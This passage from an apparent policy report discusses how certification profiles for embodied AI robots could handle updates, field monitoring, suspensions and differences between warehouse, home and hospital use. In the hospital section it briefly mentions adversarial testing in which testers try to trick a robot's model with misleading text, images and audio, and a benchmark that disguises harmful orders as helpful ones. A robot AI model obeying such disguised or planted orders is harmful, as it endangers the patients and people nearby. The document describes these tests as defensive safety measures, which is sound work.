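| A new tote of similar size, weight and surface | Yes | 299 clean moves with the new tote, then the same month on ten robots |
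| A new gripper | No | Partial reassessment |
| A new balance or stopping controller | No | Full reassessment of stopping and falling |
| A new task | No | A separate approval |
| Learning on the job | No | No adequate test yet |

This approach suits retraining for a fixed job quite well but general-purpose learning badly. A maker who wants to add tasks every week will find the plan too narrow, but a plan broad enough to cover them would mean approving changes that nobody could test in advance. Surgical robots and related systems face a similar problem. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements.

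Few makers of medical AI have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study in which only 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. One possible reason is that many makers don't know which changes they will want in two years, and robot makers may know even less.

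The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change needs no new conformity assessment if the provider defined it during the first assessment, although the Act does not say how detailed that definition must be. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission does not have to carry this rule over to machinery. For now, a robot maker has to rely on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes the maker foresaw or planned. That exemption is much looser than an FDA plan because it requires no tests or pass criteria of its own.

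### When should field data trigger a review?

The tote robot's illustrative limit is one tote dropped with nobody exposed per 1,000 moves. A robot exactly at the limit would average ten drops in 10,000 moves, which takes about ten days. But the number varies by chance, so 11 or 12 drops prove little. The probability of k drops when the average is ten is roughly

e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

Adding these probabilities for every k from 16 upwards gives 4.9%. Sixteen or more drops in 10,000 moves would be unusual for a robot that meets the limit, so that count can reasonably trigger a review. If the true drop rate had doubled, this threshold would trigger a review 84% of the time.

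Repeating the check causes false alarms. One robot completes 35 blocks of 10,000 moves a year, so a robot exactly at the limit has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. An operator checking 100 such robots separately would get about 170 false alarms a year. Robots at half the limit would produce almost none, so makers have a good reason to aim well below the limit.

Sequential tests reduce this problem. The operator can keep the same kind of running score as in testing before approval, but each drop now multiplies it by 2 and each move without a drop by 0.998/0.999. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a rate of two drops per 1,000 moves, divided by its probability at a rate of one. Whenever the score falls below 1, the operator resets it to 1. Otherwise, a year with few drops could lower the score so far that a bad fortnight afterwards would go undetected.

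If a review starts when the score reaches 200, a robot exactly at the limit will raise a false alarm about once every 2.3 years. A robot whose drop rate has doubled will trigger a review after about 12 days on average. Checking blocks of 10,000 moves instead takes at least as long to catch the doubling and raises a false alarm about every seven months.

The operator should keep one score for each robot, to catch faults such as a worn gripper, and another for the whole fleet, to catch faults that affect every robot, such as a bad update. With 100 robots, the fleet score would reveal a doubled drop rate in about two hours. The scores assume that drops are independent, so if a batch of greasy totes causes ten drops in an afternoon, the alarm may not indicate a problem with the policy, but someone should still investigate it.

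Statistics help much less with severe events because, even at the maximum rates the profile allows, these events are too rare for a pattern to appear in time. A profile therefore has to require a response to a single serious injury and use the rates of drops and near misses as early warnings.

### Dynamic certification

The measures described so far mostly protect an existing approval. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes starting with a narrow certification and revising it as evidence arrives. The certifier approves each use for a particular context. Testing starts in the laboratory, moves to closely controlled real settings where testers look for conditions that make the system fail, and ends with monitored use. A system can return to an earlier stage.

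In one example, a delivery drone must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous when a delivery robot is underneath. The designers build a mathematical model in which the chance of losing the connection is an adjustable number. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so that number is higher in a city than in a suburb, and the same drone might be acceptable only in the suburb. Field measurements then replace the initial guess. For the tote robot, the adjustable number could be how often workers are within reach. If it rose from 2% to 4%, the certifier could recalculate the near-miss risk without repeating every grasping test.

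According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, once a pair is certified, developers need to document and test only the parameters that changed, and run regression tests to confirm that the rest still holds. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to embodied AI. They suggest that a drone approved for rural flights in daylight could later earn approval for night flights or busier areas, and lose permissions if its performance gets worse.

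The proposal borrows from the approval of medicines, which regulators often allow first for a narrow group of patients. A drug stays chemically the same as its permitted uses grow, but a robot's policy may change at the same time as its domain. If near misses then rise, it is hard to tell which change was responsible, so a profile should allow only one of the two to change at a time. Bakirtzis and colleagues also do not say how much evidence each expansion needs. Because the maker will ask for expansions far more often than for restrictions, the profile should set the evidence required for each in advance.

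### Suspensions and recalls of driverless cars

A restriction can turn into a suspension, as it did for the robotaxi company Cruise in California. In August 2023, after a crash with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco while the department investigated. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

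The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was largely about whether the company had properly disclosed the dragging. The suspension had no fixed end date, but the department told Cruise the steps required to apply for reinstatement. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension was partly a downgrade. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, but its driverless taxi service never returned, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

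The pull-over was supposed to make the car safer. A profile should treat a harmful fallback as more serious than an ordinary task failure, since everyone relies on the fallback when the policy fails. The case also suggests that concealment alone should be a reason for suspension, because a certifier who can't trust the reports can't judge whether the robot is safe.

A more recent case shows why a correction needs its own evidence. During the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, which meant updating it while the cars stayed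 in service. Federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026, after further reports.

The district's request was close to what a good profile would require automatically. It would have removed the dangerous hours and places from the operating domain until tests and field data showed that the update worked, and left the rest of the service alone. A recall is a poor substitute when the remedy is a software update that might not fix the fault.

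### Does automatic suspension discourage reporting?

If every report can stop the robots, people have a strong reason not to report. The draft scheme by Eide and Holt automatically suspends a robot's autonomy after a near miss. That might work for one meal robot in a care home. But a fleet of 100 tote robots at the illustrative limit has about one near miss a day, so if each near miss stopped the whole fleet, the robots would hardly ever work. An operator would soon start recording most dropped totes as landing slightly more than 1.5 metres from anyone, so that they didn't count as near misses.

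The objection is much weaker for serious injuries, which hospital records and witnesses make hard to hide. A profile can therefore make suspension automatic for these without losing many reports. Near misses are easy to hide, so a single one should lead only to a check of the log.

The expected penalty for hiding an event should also be larger than the penalty for reporting it. Suppose a reported near miss leads to one day of restricted work, and audits of the robots' logs find half of the unreported ones. The penalty for hiding one then has to exceed two days of restricted work, or operators will do better by hiding it. A 30-day suspension makes the expected penalty 15 days. Some managers will still take the risk, particularly near the end of a quarter, so triggers should use automatic measurements wherever possible.

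### A ladder for the tote robot

The profile could arrange the measures as a ladder, with illustrative triggers.

| Step | Trigger | Permitted work | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review | Drop score reaches 200, or a single near miss | Normal work while the assessor examines the logs | Assessor finds the cause or confirms that the rates are within limits |
| 2. Restriction | Four near misses in 100,000 moves by one robot; a minor injury; a shift without near-miss monitoring; stops slower than the certificate assumes | Moves only while the zone is empty | Repair, then new tests of every affected claim |
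| 3. Downgrade | The problem remains after 60 days of restriction | A new certificate for a fenced area only | New pilot in the shared zone |
| 4. Suspension | Serious injury; unapproved software or gripper; a concealed incident | None; the robot sets down its load, kneels and powers off | Independent finding on the cause, a correction, 299 clean trials of the same situation, then two weeks at step 2 |
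| 5. Withdrawal | No adequate correction within six months; falsified records; proof that a main claim was never true | None | New application |

A serious event can go straight to step 4. If the shared software may have caused it, the suspension should cover every robot running that version, at every site. If the cause was a cracked ankle joint, the certifier can suspend only that robot and have the operator inspect the others before their next shift.

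The site supervisor should be able to restrict or stop a robot immediately, without asking anyone. Only the assessor should be able to lift a restriction or suspension, because the supervisor is also responsible for getting totes onto the conveyor and could be tempted to lift it too early.

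## How should profiles differ between warehouse, home and hospital?

Much of the tote robot's profile depends on a supervisor, trained workers and a marked zone. A home has none of these, and a hospital patient may not be able to move out of a robot's way. The table compares the tote robot with two other invented robots, a home robot that does chores and a hospital robot that brings things to patients and helps nurses turn them in bed. All the figures are illustrative.

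| Element | Warehouse | Home | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and operating domain | Totes up to 15 kg in a marked zone; trained workers only | Objects up to 2 kg, none hot, sharp or toxic; children, pets and visitors may be present; no stairs | Listed tasks on listed wards; patients may be weak, confused or attached to equipment |
| Capability and safety thresholds | 99% safe success; at most one near miss in 100,000 moves | Lower success is acceptable; stricter limits on force and falls | Very high success wherever an unfinished task harms the patient; force limits set for each patient |
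| Safeguards and fallback functions | Stop 3.8 m from a worker, set down the load, kneel | Low speed and force at all times; sit down away from people | Depends on the stage of the task; sometimes hold still until a nurse takes over |
| Test scenarios and evidence | 3,000 moves, then a pilot of 300,000 | Trials in many different homes, with child-sized dummies | Tests with mannequins, then supervised trials with patients |
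| Monitoring, intervention and reports | Site supervisor; workers report near misses | The robot detects and reports most events itself | Nurses on the ward; device law requires the maker to report serious incidents |
| Reassessment | New gripper, policy or shift pattern | New baby, house move or new kind of chore | New patient group, ward or procedure |

The warehouse is the easiest of the three because the operator decides who enters and can train them. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council, as cited in ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), recommends telling workers exactly what each emergency stop button does, since one may stop a whole zone and another only part of a machine. Homes may include young children, who can't be briefed this way. Training has limits even at work, and the white paper warns that people who supervise several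 machines may come to trust them too much and step in too late.

### Homes

The tote robot protects people mainly by keeping its distance. In a room four metres wide, a robot that stopped whenever someone came within 3.8 metres would hardly ever move. A home robot therefore has to be slow, light and soft enough for contact to be harmless, which will require force limits for children as well as adults.

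NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots on sale. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that it should reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that human operators will control it at first. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has delayed its rival robot, Optimus, until late 2027 and blames the robot's hands, durability and AI.

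*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO as a soft, slow robot that can carry about 25 kg, unload a dishwasher and water plants, but sometimes falls over. In a newspaper reporter's trial in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. For harder chores such as vacuuming, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over its body and cameras. A home profile should count these remote-controlled hours separately from autonomous hours, because they provide evidence about the robot's body and its operator but very little about its learned policy.

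1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use. They describe the published specifications as a general illustration without warranty, and cap the company's liability at the $200 deposit as far as the law allows, though some US states do not permit such caps. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale later. "Domestic use" is a poor boundary for safety because it includes a flat with a newborn and a steep staircase but excludes a quiet office with two adults.

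Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) are more useful here because they at least identify the people at risk. The terms prohibit using Spot, a four-legged robot, in homes or near children and others who may not understand its hazards, unless the documentation allows it. But a contract cannot stop the robot when a child walks in, so a profile would have to require the robot to detect the child.

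Remote operation creates a conflict between privacy and safety. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the fear that a stranger could use the robot to ransack a house. According to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an entry in an unofficial directory, the owner must approve every connection and can close off rooms or restrict the hours. These protections are sensible, but if the robot falls against a door in a closed-off room while the owner is out, nobody can connect to help. Like the tote robot, NEO needs fallbacks that work without an operator.

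The number of home robots could also make rare events common. A million robots, each making 20 moves a day, would make 7.3 billion moves a year. At the tote robot's illustrative limits, they would cause about 730 minor injuries and seven serious ones. Each household would face about a one in 137,000 chance of a serious injury per year, compared with one in 10,000 for the warehouse worker. The case for a stricter limit in homes therefore depends mainly on the children and visitors who never agreed to the risk.

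### Hospitals

A robot that stops halfway through turning a patient may leave the patient's weight on a fresh wound. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose limiting a robot's authority according to how recoverable its failures are, however competent it is. Their criteria are whether someone can detect the failure and interrupt the action, whether staff can reverse the harm or compensate for it clinically, and whether the consequences stay bounded. A robot that turns patients would fail the interruption criterion unless it could hold the patient steady until a nurse took over. In their own example of repositioning a patient, a failed criterion leads to restriction, redesign or refusal. They acknowledge that the framework still needs empirical validation.

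*Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* recommends that a nursing robot stop and call for help whenever it is uncertain, and that a nurse be able to override it within half a second. This suits a robot delivering linen better than one supporting a patient.

A hospital profile cannot fully separate capability from safety, because some losses of function are themselves dangerous. The tote robot fails safely if it leaves a tote on its shelf, but a surgical robot that lets go of a clamped artery harms the patient. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, already accounts for this by calling a clinical function "essential performance" if losing it would create an unacceptable risk. IEC 80601-2-77 applies the same approach to robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 applies it to medical robots for rehabilitation,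 assessment, compensation or alleviation.

A force limit for collisions is not enough for rehabilitation either. *Human Factor Engineering Research for Rehabilitation Robots* distinguishes preventing collisions from keeping an exercise within what the patient's condition allows. *HEalthcare Robotics' ONtology (HERON)* identifies excessive forces on soft tissue, muscles and bones as the main hazards of these robots. Bending a knee to 90 degrees may help one patient but damage another's recent surgical repair. The profile should therefore specify how clinicians choose each patient's limits and set a maximum that clinicians cannot exceed.

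Security also matters more when the person beside the robot cannot get away. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports on a perspective article in *npj Health Systems* that recommends six gates, with safety checks throughout a robot's life. The proposal would require encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. It also calls for runtime assurance and for testers who try to trick the robot's model with misleading text, images and audio. A hospital profile should adopt these tests, because a robot could mistake words from a patient's television or a poster for an order.

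There is little evidence yet for autonomous clinical work. Surgeons used the da Vinci system in 2.68 million procedures in 2024, but they directed every movement. According to Nandi, the clearest autonomous example is SRT-H, which clipped and cut during gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. Even eight flawless trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no system that provided open-ended autonomous care in sustained use. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) adds that few studies systematically report how their robots fail or how caregivers should intervene.

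Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. A robot that carries linen usually isn't a medical device, but one that turns patients probably is, so the same machine could fall under two sets of rules in one shift. *From 5G smart hospitals to 6G-enabled learning hospitals* suggests that lower-risk robots can start work earlier, while high-risk ones need validated fail-safe behaviour, human override, staff training and clearly assigned responsibility. A hospital could reasonably start by using the robot only to carry linen. If it later wanted the robot to turn patients, the maker would need clinical evidence and could handle planned updates through the change control plans in medical device law.

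### Handing someone a bottle of water

Handing over an object seems to take the same skill everywhere. When a robot hands someone a half-litre bottle, which weighs about 5 N, the load on its wrist falls as the person takes the weight, and the robot lets go once the person is carrying most of it. If it lets go too late, the robot and the person pull against each other. Letting go too soon drops the bottle, which takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so a nurse's override that takes half a second would come too late.

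The tote robot's current profile forbids this because it allows no intended contact with people, so the handover would need its own approval even in the warehouse. The table shows how the requirements might differ, again with illustrative figures.

| Requirement | Warehouse | Home | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A trained worker with a free hand orders the bottle | An adult asks for it; no child or pet is within reach | The patient is awake, and a nurse has approved the drink |
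| Contact limit | Existing limits for adult hands, such as 140 N when clamped | 20 N until there are data on children | 10 N or less, depending on the patient; no contact with tubes or wounds |
| Fallback | Keep hold, draw back the arm and stand still | Keep hold, back away and put the bottle on a table | Put it on the bedside table and call a nurse; hold still if the patient is leaning on the arm |
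| Evidence | 299 clean handovers with varied workers, gloves and heights | Clean trials in 59 homes, plus staged grabs by a child-sized dummy | 299 handovers to mannequins and volunteers, then clean trials with 59 patients |

In the home, the variety of places tested matters more than the number of handovers. A robot could hand over 299 bottles in one kitchen without showing much about how it would perform in another. If it succeeded in 59 randomly chosen homes, the same 5% limit as before would apply to the share of homes in which it would fail. The same reasoning applies to patients, whose grip and behaviour vary far more than warehouse workers' do. A patient with weak hands may never take most of the bottle's weight, so the robot needs a different rule for letting go.

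A robot can also hand something to a patient perfectly and still harm them, for example if it does so shortly before an anaesthetic. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks the robot's actions against clinical pathways, the step-by-step care plans hospitals already write. The monitor could report which requirement the robot had violated, which is more useful to a nurse than an unexplained anomaly score. The design is still conceptual. Homes do not have such plans, so a robot there would need a general rule against giving a child anything from the cleaning cupboard.

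Assessors should also test whether the robot responds to the meaning of an order. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) rewrites harmful orders as helpful ones with similar length and sentence structure. A robot that refuses both versions, or obeys both, isn't distinguishing harmful orders from helpful ones.

### How many profiles should there be?

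A complete profile for every combination of three domains, ten tasks and four kinds of robot body would require 120 documents, most of which would repeat the same definitions and test methods. A common core plus one module for each domain, each task and each kind of body would require only 18. Some combinations would still need extra tests, such as carrying laundry up the stairs.

ISO's machine safety standards already have this structure. Type A standards give general principles, Type B standards cover matters common to many machines, and Type C standards each cover one kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the other two types. Similarly, the particular medical standards for surgical and rehabilitation robots can modify the general one.

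ISO 25874, a Type B draft, covers safety requirements that industrial and service robots share, but it is only a partial common core. According to ISO, it excludes medical robots, robots that lift people, and all robots covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a Type C draft, excludes homes and medical robots. A company that wants one humanoid to work in all three domains will therefore have to use several standards.

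A certification scheme could put more into its core: definitions, methods for measuring force and stopping time, the log format, and the rules for suspending a certificate. The domain module would set the pass marks, the fallback, the required scenarios and who may be present. Liu's article in Communications of the ACM cites ISO 18497, which covers automated farm machinery, as an existing standard for one domain.

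A place should get its own module if people there are less able to protect themselves, or if a fallback that is safe elsewhere would be dangerous there. By this test, two ordinary warehouses can share a module, but a single module for hospitals may be too broad. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) developed a method for managing the hazards of a single hospital robot, MammoBot, which supports patients during X-ray mammography. MammoBot shares few hazards with a delivery robot in the corridor.

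The white paper from Singapore makes a good case for starting with individual sectors. It recommends limiting certificates to specific conditions, such as hospital wards or outdoor loading docks. It describes staged trials in which driverless shuttles in the Punggol district keep a safety operator on board until they meet national standards. Work in one sector can also reveal gaps in the common core. In 2018, robots from different makers blocked one another in the corridors of Changi General Hospital because they had no common protocol. The solution developed into Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates mixed fleets of robots, which a large business park now also uses.

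Industry representatives told ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore that they wanted clarity and consistency in data governance rather than rigid rules. More than 140 of them attended the workshop behind the white paper, so the paper is a better guide to what companies want than to what patients or parents would accept. Flexible guidance makes sense for data formats, but limits on serious injury should be binding.

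### What went wrong with Protection Profiles

Computer security has used something close to certification profiles since the 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a Protection Profile sets requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. Each maker describes its product in a Security Target, where it may claim that the product meets a profile. A licensed laboratory checks the claims.

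In 2002 Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. The profile it met assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption that did not fit the internet. The level showed how thoroughly evaluators had checked Microsoft's claims, but buyers could easily mistake it for a measure of how well the system would resist attack. A warehouse robot's certificate could mislead in the same way if it was backed by excellent evidence but assumed that nobody ever entered the aisle.

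Makers could also skip the Protection Profile and write a Security Target that left out awkward functions. Evaluations were expensive, and so slow that a newer version of the product was often on sale by the time the certificate arrived. In 2014 the participating countries limited mutual recognition mainly to jointly written profiles and lower assurance levels. A robot scheme should begin with profiles that makers cannot rewrite, and print the main assumptions on the first page of every certificate.

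### Objections to separate profiles

The history of the Common Criteria supports the worry that makers will choose the easiest profile. A maker might certify a robot for workplaces closed to the public and then sell it to a supermarket for restocking shelves. Using it there would be acceptable at night, when the store is closed, but not during opening hours. The place of use should therefore determine the profile. The robot's checks before each task can help enforce this, but an operator could still lie about the conditions, so the scheme also needs inspections.

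ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that different requirements for each customer and sector can keep robots from getting beyond pilots. A common core would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a maker entering a new sector would still have to pay for new scenarios.

Those costs favour large firms. If testing for one profile cost €600,000, a maker that sold 10,000 robots would add €60 to the price of each, while one that sold 100 would add €6,000. Publicly funded test sites would help, as would letting small makers buy stopping controllers that are already certified separately. Looser limits for small fleets would be a mistake, because a worker faces the same risk beside a given robot whether the maker has sold ten or 10,000. A small maker could instead start with closer supervision and collect its evidence more slowly. Even with this help, some small firms will probably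 stay out of hospitals, so the objection is partly right.

A general-purpose robot might also need dozens of certificates. Testing for ordinary failures would still be manageable. If a home robot has 40 chores and each needs 299 trials without a failure, the total is 11,960 trials, or about 200 hours at one a minute. Showing that severe injuries are rare takes far more evidence, but much of it can be reused for chores with similar loads and movements.

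Owners will soon want a robot to do chores that are not on any fixed list, so a home profile should define tasks by their hazards. For example, an approval to move unbreakable objects that weigh up to 2 kg and are not hot, sharp or toxic would cover toys, laundry and much of the shopping. Cooking would need a separate approval.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) suggests that a robot with broad abilities may need safeguards that can recognize an equally broad range of hazards. A general safeguard that worked could allow one certificate to replace many. But the safeguard would probably be a learned model too, so an assessor would first have to test it in each domain.
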